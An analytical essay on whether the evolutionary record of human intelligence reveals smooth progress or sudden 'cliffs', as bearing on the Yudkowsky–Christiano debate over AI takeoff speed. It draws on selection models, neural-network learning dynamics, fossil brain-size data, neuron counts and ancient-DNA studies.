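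His evidence is the breadth of human ability. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Much the same brains could later build a nuclear plant, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection works by adding genes, and Yudkowsky says it can't have added very many since the split from chimpanzees, so there must be a fairly small change in design that makes many subjects learnable at once, whether or not selection favored ability in them.

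This argument is better than the one from constant pressure because it doesn't depend on when selection began. Late selection might explain why toolmaking improved when it did, but not why getting better at toolmaking and rivalry also made nuclear engineering possible.

Such broad ability could still have evolved gradually. A small gain in general learning ability could bring a small gain in every subject, and thousands of such gains could add up to a human mind. People also took thousands of years to master metallurgy and nuclear physics, with each generation starting from what the last one knew. So Yudkowsky has good evidence that one set of abilities can serve many purposes, but he hasn't shown that a few mutations produced them.

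Yudkowsky also objects to how Christiano treats the burden of proof. Christiano explains why evolution might be a special case, then goes back to expecting the smooth progress seen in most technologies, which Yudkowsky calls an argument from ignorance. He wanted Christiano to say how capability had depended on selection in the human line and work out from this what should happen when people optimise for usefulness. He also denies that a nearly complete design usually has nearly the full effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our impact on the world.

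In the conversation, Christiano suggested that cultural evolution had overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast, and that AI would overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky asked when cultural evolution had done so, and Christiano gave no date. They also couldn't agree on how to measure progress in AI. Christiano attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, much as he attributes the human rise to selection that began late.

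Yudkowsky is right that late selection for intelligence is no reason to expect a smooth landscape. We could infer smoothness from evolution only if we knew how selection for reproduction moved our ancestors across the landscape of intelligence, and how a direct search for intelligence would have moved them. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes this point against Christiano, but still counts the human rise as weak evidence for cliffs because evolution's steps are small. However, a rise made in small steps is evidence only that the landscape is steep, not that it has cliffs.

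A reply below that post argues more cautiously that if selection for general intelligence began very late, we can learn little from the earlier record about how capability responds to selection. Progress after that point could have been continuous and still fast by evolutionary standards, or our ancestors could have reached a cliff soon after selection turned towards intelligence. Christiano's argument therefore removes evidence for cliffs but doesn't provide evidence that the landscape is smooth.

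## What can a growth curve reveal when the optimisation process is unknown?

Late selection and a cliff can both explain a fast rise because growth in capability depends on two things at once. Let *C* be capability, *t* time and *P* cumulative selection, the sum of all the optimisation pressure so far. The chain rule of calculus gives:

d*C*/d*t* = d*C*/d*P* × d*P*/d*t*

rate of growth = slope of the landscape × optimisation pressure

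The slope of the growth curve here is the capability gained per unit of selection. It matches the slope of the landscape only if every unit of selection moves the design the same distance, which is often not the case.

We can at best infer the growth rate from fossils and tools, and that rate is the product of selection pressure and the slope of the landscape. We can pick any history of selection pressure that never falls to zero and divide the growth rate at each moment by the pressure at that moment. Together with the pressures we picked, the resulting slopes reproduce the record exactly. Better dating would make the growth curve more precise, but we could choose the pressures just as freely.

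In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same idea to AI, defining the rate of change in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so high recalcitrance corresponds to a gentle slope. If a company triples its effort and its progress only doubles in speed, recalcitrance has risen by half. The company can calculate this because it knows roughly how much effort it put in. We can't do the same calculation for *Homo erectus*, because nobody recorded how strongly selection favoured intelligence in that species.

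### Two histories with the same curve

Suppose capability in the human line rose by 1 unit per million years for 4 million years, and then by 10 units per million years for 2 million. Two models could produce this growth. In Model A, the landscape's slope is constant and selection becomes ten times stronger for the last 2 million years. In Model B, selection is constant and the slope becomes ten times steeper over that period.

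| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection per million years, early | 1 | 1 |
| Selection per million years, late | 10 | 1 |
| Capability per unit of selection, early | 1 | 1 |
| Capability per unit of selection, late | 1 | 10 |
| Total rise in capability | 24 | 24 |
| Cumulative selection | 24 | 6 |

The two histories are identical when plotted against time but differ when plotted against cumulative selection. Model A is then a straight line, while Model B climbs 4 units over the first four units of selection and 20 over the next two. An independent measure of selection would therefore distinguish the models. A relative measure would be enough, since we would only need to know whether selection was ten times stronger late than early. Geneticists can now measure selection in ancient DNA, but only for a small final part of the six million years.

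Selection and slope could also both have risen. If each rose by a factor of about 3.2, the curve would again be the same, and cumulative selection would be about 10 units.

Even Model B has no cliff. Its last two units of selection bring 10 units of capability each, and half a unit would bring 5, so the landscape is steep there but smooth. Measuring selection could show where the landscape was steep, but we would need much finer measurements to find a cliff.

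### What a breeder can measure

Animal breeders face the same problem with better data. Their standard formula, the breeder's equation, is:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their generation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. The response is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose a population of dogs averages 100 points on a problem-solving test and a breeder mates only dogs that average 110. With a heritability of 0.4, the puppies will average 104.

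A breeder who has recorded the 10-point differential and the 4-point response can divide the response by the differential to get a heritability of 0.4. Someone who knows only that the average rose by 4 points, as a palaeontologist does, can't tell this case from one with a differential of 40 and a heritability of 0.1.

The response to selection also depends on the amount of heritable variation, which is a separate unknown from the slope of the landscape. If all the dogs were clones, selection would have no genetic differences to work on, and the puppies would be no better than their parents' generation however steep the landscape was. *Adaptive landscapes genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* describes the convenient case where variation stays roughly constant and a trait's average changes in proportion to the selection on it. A standard reason for expecting constant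 variation is a theory in which selection shifts the average without changing the variation, but the paper also shows that this theory depends on a special assumption about how the effects of genes are distributed. Constant variation may be a reasonable approximation for a few generations of dogs, but it is a much riskier assumption over the 240,000 generations of hominin evolution.

The slope of the landscape also affects the strength of selection. As Yudkowsky notes, when a trait affects reproduction, more variation in the trait automatically means more selection on it. On steep ground, the same genetic differences produce larger differences in capability, so selection has more to act on. Steep ground could therefore cause part of the stronger selection in a history like Model A. To correct for this, a geneticist would have to estimate how many extra offspring one additional unit of capability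 brought, as well as how much the successful parents differed from everyone else.

A trait can also change because selection acts on a different trait that shares some of its genes. For this case the equation becomes:

response of trait 2 = (genetic covariance of traits 1 and 2 ÷ total variance of trait 1) × selection differential on trait 1

The genetic covariance measures how much the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. Suppose the breeder chooses dogs only for calmness, which has a variance of 100 and a genetic covariance of 20 with problem-solving. If the chosen parents score 10 points above average for calmness, problem-solving rises by 2 points per generation. With a covariance of −20, it would fall by 2 points.

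Indirect selection is a serious complication for hominins, since selection for social skill or toolmaking may have improved our ancestors' capacity for science long before anyone did any. If we looked only for direct selection on scientific ability, we would find none, and no finite slope could explain how capability rose under zero selection pressure. We would need to know which traits selection acted on, and how strongly their genes overlapped with those for the abilities we care about.

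### Yudkowsky's correction for selection

Yudkowsky addressed part of this problem in his 2013 report. He thinks selection on hominin brains grew stronger because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more they competed through them. He writes that people are much more likely than scorpions to compete on brains rather than armour. The total selection a species can undergo has mathematical limits, but within them selection can shift quite suddenly from one trait to another.

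If so, a later million years contained more selection for intelligence than an earlier one. Capability should then accelerate less when plotted against cumulative selection than against time. Yudkowsky accepts that stronger selection could entirely explain any acceleration in the growth of hominin brains, with each unit of selection bringing the same gain throughout, as in a gentler version of Model A.

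He then considers an extreme case, in which selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. The last 1.8 million years would then contain as much selection as 1.8 billion years at the old rate, which is longer than animals have existed. The human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with some adjustments, though we might expect that much selection to have built a largely new organ.

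Yudkowsky's explanation is that some improvements have to come in sequence, because a mutation that depends on another can't spread far until the other is common. Stronger selection can make each useful mutation spread faster, or let more independent mutations spread at the same time, but the parts of a complex mechanism still have to spread one after another. He therefore expects a species to have a lot of old, complex machinery and a few newer improvements that don't depend on one another.

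By his formula, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread, so a chain of 100 such mutations, spreading one after another, takes at least 87,500 generations, or about 2.2 million years. If selection for intelligence became ten times stronger by favouring ten times as many mutations, each still with a 3% advantage, independent improvements would arrive ten times faster, but the chain would take just as long.

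So the same amount of selection doesn't always change the design by the same amount. If half of the early growth in Model A came from independent improvements and half from chains like this one, ten times as much selection would make growth only 5.5 times faster. To match the curve, the landscape would still have to become about 1.8 times steeper. Even if late selection was strong, it may explain only part of an acceleration.

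Yudkowsky also uses the formula to argue that the gain from each mutation can't have fallen very far. Cutting a mutation's advantage from 3% to 0.03% reduces its chance of spreading from 6% to 0.06%, and a mutation that does spread then takes 87,500 generations. He mentions a claim that human genetic change became a hundred times faster after farming began, though he suspects much of this change involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat. He argues that even a hundredfold increase would leave little room for the gain from each mutation to have shrunk.

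This limit applies to reproductive advantage, which may not track capability closely. Yudkowsky's own counterexample is runaway sexual selection. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring. The gain in capability per mutation could then shrink greatly while mutations kept spreading. He considers this a strained reading of the evidence as a whole, but his argument depends on a stable relationship between intelligence and number of offspring, which the growth curve can't establish.

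### Jumps on smooth ground

So far we have assumed that steady selection on an even slope produces steady growth. Several models of evolution and learning show that it need not, which makes it even harder to infer the landscape from the curve.

One of the simplest is in Newman, Cohen and Kipnis (1985), in *Neo-darwinian evolution implies punctuated equilibria*. (Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern in which species hardly change for long periods and then change quickly.) Their equation follows the average value *x* of some inherited trait:

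d*x* = *F*′(*x*) d*t* + *a* d*W*

*F* is a fitness landscape, which gives reproductive success for each value of the trait. The first term moves the population uphill on *F*, and the second adds random variation of strength *a*. Suppose *F* has two rounded hills with a valley between them. A population on the lower hill stays near the top because selection undoes most random changes. Eventually an unusual run of them carries the population across the valley, and selection takes it up the higher hill. Lande (1985), in *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population*, analysed a similar model and found that a population under appreciable selection is likely to spend a very long time around its original peak. *Punctuated evolution for the quasispecies model* reports that the crossing can be vastly shorter than the wait.

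Fossils from such a population would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, although the hills are smooth and the rules of selection never change. If capability varies smoothly with the trait, it would jump too, even though there is no cliff.

The length of the wait depends heavily on population size. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) explain that it grows exponentially with population size in models of this type. If a valley multiplies the wait by 10,000 for a population of 1,000 animals, it multiplies it by 100 million for a population of 2,000. In a model in *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution*, larger populations also stay longer on each plateau, but climb faster once they start climbing. Two species with different population sizes could therefore produce quite different curves on the same landscape.

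van Nimwegen and Crutchfield think the picture of a whole population crossing a valley is misleading. A few mutants can cross while everyone else stays on the hill, and their descendants can then take over. In their own model, every route from the current best genome to a better one passes through several inferior genomes. The wait depends mostly on how many mutations the route requires and much less on how inferior the genomes along it are. If the genomes on the way are no worse than the starting one, the population can drift through them, and this is faster by orders of magnitude. The authors conclude that populations usually escape from a plateau in this way, so valley crossings of Newman's kind may be less common than the simple model suggests. It also means that a flat record is no proof that evolution had stopped, because the genomes may have been changing all along.

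Populations can also advance in bursts without crossing a valley or a flat region. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, model a large population in which helpful mutations are rare. It waits at a saddle point, a place on the landscape where most directions lead down but a few lead up. The average wait for a mutation in one of the upward directions is:

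waiting time ≈ 1 ÷ (*k* × *λ* × *N*)

Here *k* is the number of helpful mutations within reach, *λ* the rate at which each occurs per individual, and *N* the population size. A successful mutation takes over in on the order of ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *s* is its advantage. If a population of 100,000 waits 10,000 generations for a mutation with a 5% advantage, the takeover lasts a few hundred generations, so more than nine-tenths of the time passes without improvement.

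These jumps are sudden but small, each adding only a few per cent to fitness. The jumps don't show that evolution on a smooth landscape could turn an ape into a human in one burst, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe their landscape as rugged. They do add that one helpful mutation can make others helpful, so a single transition may include several mutations.

The bursts depend on helpful mutations being scarce, which the model assumes because existing species are already well adapted. Bakhtin and colleagues say a sudden change in what is advantageous is probably an exception, since it may temporarily make many more mutations helpful. If most mutations were helpful, they would take over the population in rapid succession, with no plateaus. This fits Christiano's account of late selection quite well, since the population would improve quickly and almost continuously until the easy gains ran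 out.

The rise would then slow down even on a constant slope. Bakhtin and colleagues consider a population that is *k* mutations away from a local peak and can acquire them in any order. With 100 improvements left, the next one takes a hundredth as long to arrive as the last one will. By their formula, the second 50 improvements take about six and a half times as long as the first 50. If every improvement adds the same amount of capability, the curve flattens, and we could easily mistake this for diminishing returns on intelligence.

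Neural networks can learn in stages for a different reason. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks simple enough to solve exactly, in which the output is the input multiplied by successive layers of weights. In the smallest case, the network has to learn one relationship of strength *s* between input and output. It has one weight *a* in the first layer and one weight *b* in the second, and its estimate of the relationship is *u = ab*. The error is proportional to (*s − ab*)², which has no cliffs anywhere. If the weights start out equal, gradient descent changes the estimate at the rate:

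d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)/*τ*

The constant *τ* sets the unit of time. When both weights are tiny, changing one barely affects the output, because the other multiplies it by nearly zero. Learning is therefore very slow at first and speeds up as the weights grow.

With *s* and *τ* both equal to 1 and an initial estimate of one millionth, the network takes 5.8 units of time to learn the first 10% of the relationship and only 2.2 more to get from 10% to 90%. If the initial estimate is one trillionth, the first stage takes 12.7 units and the second still takes 2.2, so the length of the plateau here reflects where training began. Making only half of each weight's total change confirms that there is no cliff, because the estimate is then already at 25% of its final value.

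A network with several relationships to learn goes from strongest to weakest, and a relationship half as strong takes about twice as long to learn. Its performance can therefore alternate between plateaus and rapid improvement. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they trained a more realistic, nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) describes plateaus as a recurring surprise in neural network training, and cites early work that traced them to symmetries in how weights represent a function.

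The same staircase appears on landscapes that have cliffs. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds into shapes that determine what it can do, and many sequences fold into the same shape. A formula in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* implies that molecules 100 letters long have, on average, about 2 × 10³⁶ sequences per shape. In simulations reviewed in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, RNA populations drift for a long time among sequences with the same shape. Eventually one molecule reaches a sequence one mutation away from a better shape, and when that mutation occurs, the shape changes abruptly. A graph of performance over time would show plateaus and jumps, much like those of Saxe's network.

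### Smooth curves from cliffs

Cliffs can also produce a smooth curve. Suppose a single mutation raises an animal's capability from 1 to 1,000, which is as clear a cliff as anyone could ask for. The mutation starts in one animal and spreads. If *x* is the share of the population that carries it and *s* is its reproductive advantage, then in the model of Bakhtin and colleagues:

d*x*/d*t* = *s* × *x*(1 − *x*)

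The population's average capability is 1 + 999*x*, so it follows the same S-shaped curve as *x*. The equation for that curve is the same as the one for Saxe's network, apart from the constants. The average capability of a population with a cliff and the progress of a network without one can therefore follow the same curve.

The cliff would be visible in the differences between individuals. Halfway through the spread of the mutation, half of the animals have a capability of 1 and the other half have 1,000. If many small mutations had produced the same rise, most animals would be near the average. To tell the cases apart, we would need to compare many individuals who lived at about the same time during the transition, which might last only about ten thousand years with a 5% advantage.

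Many small cliffs can merge in the same way. A species might have 1,000 separate skills, each useless until one particular mutation completes it. If we measure overall capability as the share of skills that work, each skill appears all at once but adds only 0.1 percentage points to the total. The total therefore rises almost in a straight line if the mutations arrive at a steady average rate. The number that arrive between two measurements varies by chance, but if the average is 400, the typical variation is only about 20, or 5%. Errors in dating fossils and scoring tools would easily hide that variation.

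A smooth record of overall capability is therefore weak evidence about any single skill. The same is true in AI, where researchers have reported that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. If a dangerous ability develops like the skills in this example, we can't predict from a steady average score when it will appear.

### When the landscape can be recovered

With enough additional information, we could still work back from a growth curve to the landscape. We would need to know which traits selection acted on, how strong it was over time (at least in relative terms), how much heritable variation the population had, and how often useful mutations were available. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* makes the general point that both the shape of the landscape and chance in a finite population determine where evolution goes. Even a perfect reconstruction would cover only the path our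 ancestors took, because the record contains no evidence about designs that evolution never tried.

Statistical tests can provide some of this information. Walsh (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, describes comparing the observed rate of change with the rate expected from chance alone, given the population's size, its genetic variation and the time available. Researchers can also check whether a series of fossils looks more like an undirected random walk, a walk with a consistent direction, or no real change. A positive result suggests that selection was at work. We would still have to estimate how strong the selection was and how much capability increased per unit of selection.

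We would also have to allow for our history being one that succeeded. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Hanson, imagines many people who each have a few hours to pick a series of locks, where every lock takes far longer than that on average. A few get lucky and open them all. Among them, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will have taken no longer, on average, than one that normally takes 10, because anyone who spent long on either ran out of time. In the same way, a step in evolution that nearly always fails could look quick on the rare planets where someone exists to study it. Yudkowsky thinks the interval from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to be a plausible candidate for such a step, so the problem mainly affects much earlier stages of evolution.

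Even without a full history of selection, we may be able to estimate the least the landscape must have steepened. Suppose capability began to rise ten times faster, while the total selection on the species and the distance each unit of selection moved the design stayed the same. If intelligence already accounted for a fifth of all selection at the start, its share could have grown at most fivefold, so the landscape must have become at least twice as steep. If it accounted for only a fiftieth, its share could have grown up to fiftyfold, which is enough to explain the faster rise without any change in slope.

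## What does the evolutionary record show about the speed and shape of the rise?

The volume inside a fossil skull gives a reliable estimate of brain size. This volume more than tripled between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Few other traits have left such a long record. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists the only traits that researchers can plot against time with usable resolution as brain volume, foraging range and some measures of technology. Cooperation may have mattered just as much, but it has no accepted measure.

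### Gradual growth or steps?

Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in short bursts between long periods without change. They disagree partly because some studied single species while others studied all hominins together. Du, Zipkin and colleagues therefore examined both levels in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018).

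For hominins as a whole, Du and colleagues grouped skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago into intervals of 200,000 years and compared six statistical models of average brain size. In the three simplest models, brain size followed a steady trend, wandered at random or stayed near a fixed value. In the other three, it stayed near a fixed value until some date and then settled at a new value, began to wander or began to grow. The steady trend fitted best by a wide margin, even when they changed the length of the intervals.

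But average brain size can rise without any species changing, if small-brained species die out or new large-brained ones appear. In George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years*, Du compares the possible causes of the rise to the ways a football coach can get a bigger team, by sending the players to the gym, recruiting larger ones or cutting the smallest. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge thought that hominin species had hardly changed and that the average rose because larger-brained species did better than the others.

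Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the rise in brain size. This share fell to 64% when they divided the same fossils among more species, because some of the growth within a lineage then counted as one species replacing another. Much of the rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* about 2 million years ago and the disappearance of smaller-brained hominins.

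Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion with 285 skulls, the oldest about 7 million years old. They found a statistically significant increase in brain size relative to body size over time within species, but not from earlier species to later ones. The number of times a lineage had split into new species made no significant difference, which is evidence against bursts of growth when new species formed. The result held when the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, which they did because many of the dates and species labels are uncertain and 184 of the skulls had no body weight of their own.

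Brains also grew faster within later species. Brain size changed little in *Australopithecus africanus* but quickly in *Homo heidelbergensis* and especially the Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues suggest that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species than in others, and that brains may have grown in a feedback loop with culture or language. The pattern fits Christiano's account of late selection, but it would fit a steepening landscape just as well, since skulls show only the combined effect of selection and the landscape's slope.

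*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* criticises the gradual account as a habit left over from a time when anthropologists had very few hominin fossils. In 1950 the biologist Ernst Mayr told them that only one hominin species could exist at a time, which made a single line of steady change seem natural. The criticism has some merit, because the drop from 88% to 64% shows that the result depends partly on how researchers divide the fossils into species.

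Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found steps. He merged fourteen earlier collections into one series of 233 skulls from the broad lineage leading to modern humans, without dividing them into species. When he grouped them into intervals of 100,000 years, brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. He found no simple explanation for the turning points in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour. His description of each phase also depends on the length of the intervals:

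| Length of interval | First phase | Second phase | Third phase | Fourth phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | No change | Random change | No change | Random change |
| 100,000 years | No change | Growth | No change | Growth |
| 200,000 years | Random change | Growth | Random change | Growth |

A straight line through the whole series shows only growth. Gingerich prefers intervals of 100,000 years because this is roughly the precision of the dates.

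So both descriptions can be reasonable for much the same set of skulls. The choice between them matters less than it seems to for the question of cliffs, because even the shorter of Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted 500,000 years, or 20,000 generations, which is plenty of time to climb a smooth slope in small steps.

### The rate per generation

Suppose average brain size grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 2 million years, with 25 years per generation. Suppose also that the spread within a population at any one time, measured as a standard deviation, was 10% of the average. On a scale of natural logarithms, a spread of 10% is about 0.10 whatever the size of the brain, so:

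total rise = ln(1,350 ÷ 450) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 11 standard deviations

number of generations = 2,000,000 ÷ 25 = 80,000

average rate = 11 ÷ 80,000 ≈ 0.00014 standard deviations per generation

This is about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Gingerich makes the same assumptions about generations and spread, and gets 0.00011 for his longer series.

At this rate, average brain size didn't have to jump much from one generation to the next, and skulls of intermediate size show that it didn't go from an ape's to a modern human's in a single jump. But a low average rate doesn't rule out smaller bursts. Eleven jumps of one standard deviation each would produce the whole rise and leave more than 79,900 generations with no change.

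Gingerich also estimates how much brain size typically changed from one generation to the next, by extrapolating from the differences between skulls of various ages. He gets 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times the long-run average, so most of these changes must have cancelled out. If they had all been increases, brains would have tripled in size in 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. The estimate may well be too high, because he has only two or three skulls per date on average, and small samples differ by chance. It falls to 0.009 when he first averages the skulls in each 100,000-year interval.

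We can't tell from any of these rates whether there was a cliff in capability at a given brain size. Suppose a small change in wiring gave a population with 900-cubic-centimetre brains the ability to use grammar. Their capability might have risen enormously while their skulls stayed the same size. Or suppose the ability came with the last few cubic centimetres of growth before 900. Average brain size would still have passed through 900 at the same slow rate as before.

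Brain volume is a poor guide to what an individual can do. In one of the samples that Gingerich uses to estimate the spread of brain volume, 906 modern people averaged 1,244 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 124. If the sizes follow a bell curve, about one person in forty has a brain smaller than 1,000 cubic centimetres. Du and colleagues end their series half a million years ago because fossil skulls then begin to overlap in size with those of modern people. We can't tell from a skull volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres whether its owner could have learned to read.

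### Between one fossil and the next

In the middle of the hominin record, dates are typically uncertain by about 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. A transition that lasted 1,000 generations would therefore look instantaneous. Yudkowsky's figure for the spread of a mutation with a 3% advantage is 875 generations, so four such mutations could spread one after another between two neighbouring points in the series.

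Du and colleagues have indirect evidence that brains did grow in bursts too short for the fossils to show. They calculated how much growth to expect from selection of ordinary strength:

growth over *t* generations = (1 + *eβ*)^*t*

Here *β* is the strength of selection and *e* is how readily the trait responds to it. The calculation uses 0.28 for *β*, the median from published studies of selection on various physical traits, and 0.00006 for *e*, an estimate from modern humans. With these values, brains should grow by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations of 27 years. Brains in the fossil lineages grew more slowly than this in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago.

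From this they infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of no change or random drift. That's plausible, but weaker selection acting all the time would also explain the slow growth.

The formula is more useful for showing how little selection the rise required. If the assumed selection had acted continuously, brains would have tripled in about 65,000 generations, or 1.8 million years. So selection of ordinary strength could account for all the growth in brain size, without any mutation of unusually large effect. This assumes that brain size responded to selection as readily throughout that period as it does in modern humans, which nobody can check.

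Selection may not have favoured large brains directly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand because brain size is genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles that mature late in development, not because selection favours larger brains directly. The correlation appears under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. The model doesn't prove that human brains evolved this way, but it gives another reason not to treat growth in brain size as a measure of selection for intelligence.

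### Counting neurons

Volume is also a poor way to compare species, because some animals pack many more neurons into the same space. To count neurons, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, and chimpanzee brains an estimated 28 billion. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size, and humans have about as many as expected for a primate brain of our size. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

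Her finding makes it less likely that our ancestors needed a radically new kind of brain to surpass other apes. It also fits the slow growth in brain size in the fossil record, since a hominin with a brain of 900 cubic centimetres would have had about 57 billion neurons by the same rule. But it doesn't imply that capability grows in proportion to the number of neurons, or that human neurons connect to one another as a chimpanzee's do, so there could still be a cliff in the wiring or at a particular number of neurons.

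Elephants are a test of whether more neurons mean more capability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Almost 98% of these are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours. That suggests we should count neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

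Crows and their relatives support this. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has around 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to our cortex. Some monkeys with much larger brains have about as many, which may help explain why ravens solve problems that people once thought only primates could solve.

Even so, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation. One published count gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion, more than twice the human number. Either this count is badly wrong, or something else matters a great deal, such as how the neurons are connected or whether an animal has hands.

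Body size complicates these comparisons further. Biologists long assumed that brain size followed body size along a straight line on logarithmic scales. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared 4,679 animal species and found that the line is curved almost everywhere. A species can therefore seem to have an unusually large or small brain for its body only because researchers compared it with a straight line.

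We would most like to know how capability changed between the chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons and our 86 billion. Gorillas and orangutans have only slightly more than chimpanzees, an estimated 33 billion, and no living primate falls between them and us. With data only from apes and humans, we can draw either a smooth curve or a cliff between them.

### Genes that only humans have

Geneticists have found a few candidates for a genetic cliff among the genes that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

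The best known is ARHGAP11B, which arose about 5 million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene. Later, a change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. A group led by Wieland Huttner in Dresden put the gene into mouse embryos and found that it multiplied the cells that produce neurons for the cortex. In some embryos, the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In fetuses of marmosets, a small monkey, the gene produced a larger and more folded cortex. Without the one-letter change, the copy doesn't multiply the cells that produce neurons.

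So a single DNA letter can have a large effect on how a brain develops, which is what a genetic cliff would require. But a large effect on development need not produce a large gain in capability. The researchers did not let the marmosets be born, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Mice that grew up with the gene had a larger cortex but did only somewhat better on tests of flexible memory.

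The timing also counts against the simple story that this gene made us human, as does the gene's presence in Neanderthals. Brains hardly grew until about 2 million years ago, some 3 million years after the copy arose. The decisive letter may have changed much later than the copy arose, but nobody has a good date for it.

NOTCH2NL is a family of genes that delay certain cells in the developing brain from turning into neurons. The cells divide more times first, so the brain ends up with more neurons. Other African apes have copies that don't work, and a repair in our ancestors 3 to 4 million years ago seems to have made one copy functional. People who lack a stretch of DNA near these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have unusually large ones. But that stretch also contains other genes. Both conditions raise the risk of developmental and psychiatric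 disorders, so having more copies clearly doesn't simply increase capability.

The fossils roughly limit how much any one such gene enlarged the brain. Three genes that each enlarged it by 44% would triple its size. But each would have raised the average by almost four standard deviations, perhaps within a thousand generations, so the skulls should fall into distinct groups with few sizes in between. Du and colleagues and Püschel and colleagues found gradual growth instead, which makes such large effects unlikely. The genes probably had smaller effects on size, or needed other mutations before they had their full effect. This limit doesn't apply to mutations that changed the brain's wiring without changing its size, which are much harder to find.

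### Selection in the last 10,000 years

DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists measure selection as it happened. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had become steadily more or less common than migration and mixing between populations would predict. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, and estimate there are thousands more.

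For traits that depend on many genes, the study used *polygenic scores*, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for results on intelligence tests, 1.12 for household income, and 0.63 for years of schooling. Most of this happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no significant change.

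Taken at face value, the intelligence score rose by about 0.0019 standard deviations per generation, roughly thirteen times the average rate for hominin brain size. But these are standard deviations of the score, not of ability. If the score accounted for 10% of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score would predict a rise of only about 0.23 standard deviations in test results, or 3 to 4 IQ points.

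There are good reasons not to take it at face value. Burt (2023), in *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science*, lists environmental confounding and unknown biology among the problems with these scores. For example, a variant may be associated with more schooling only because it is common in families who live near good schools. Differences in ancestry can mislead in a similar way. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the score for height when they left out their correction for ancestry, but the trend disappeared when they included it.

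To test whether ancestry had also caused the trend in schooling, they recalculated it with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is largely separate. The trend remained. It also appeared with weights from comparisons within families, which ancestry can't distort, though this evidence was much weaker because the studies are small. So the genetic change is probably real. Its effect on the people who carried the variants is much less clear, since nobody 8,000 years ago went to school or took an intelligence test. Many of the same variants are also associated with lower body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason.

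The trends in all three scores come from hundreds of variants. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the trends were no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the landscape is fairly smooth near modern humans, where most single variants make little difference to these traits. But variation among living people can't reveal a cliff our ancestors already climbed. Once a very useful mutation has spread to everyone, as ARHGAP11B has, people no longer differ in it, so it isn't part of the score.

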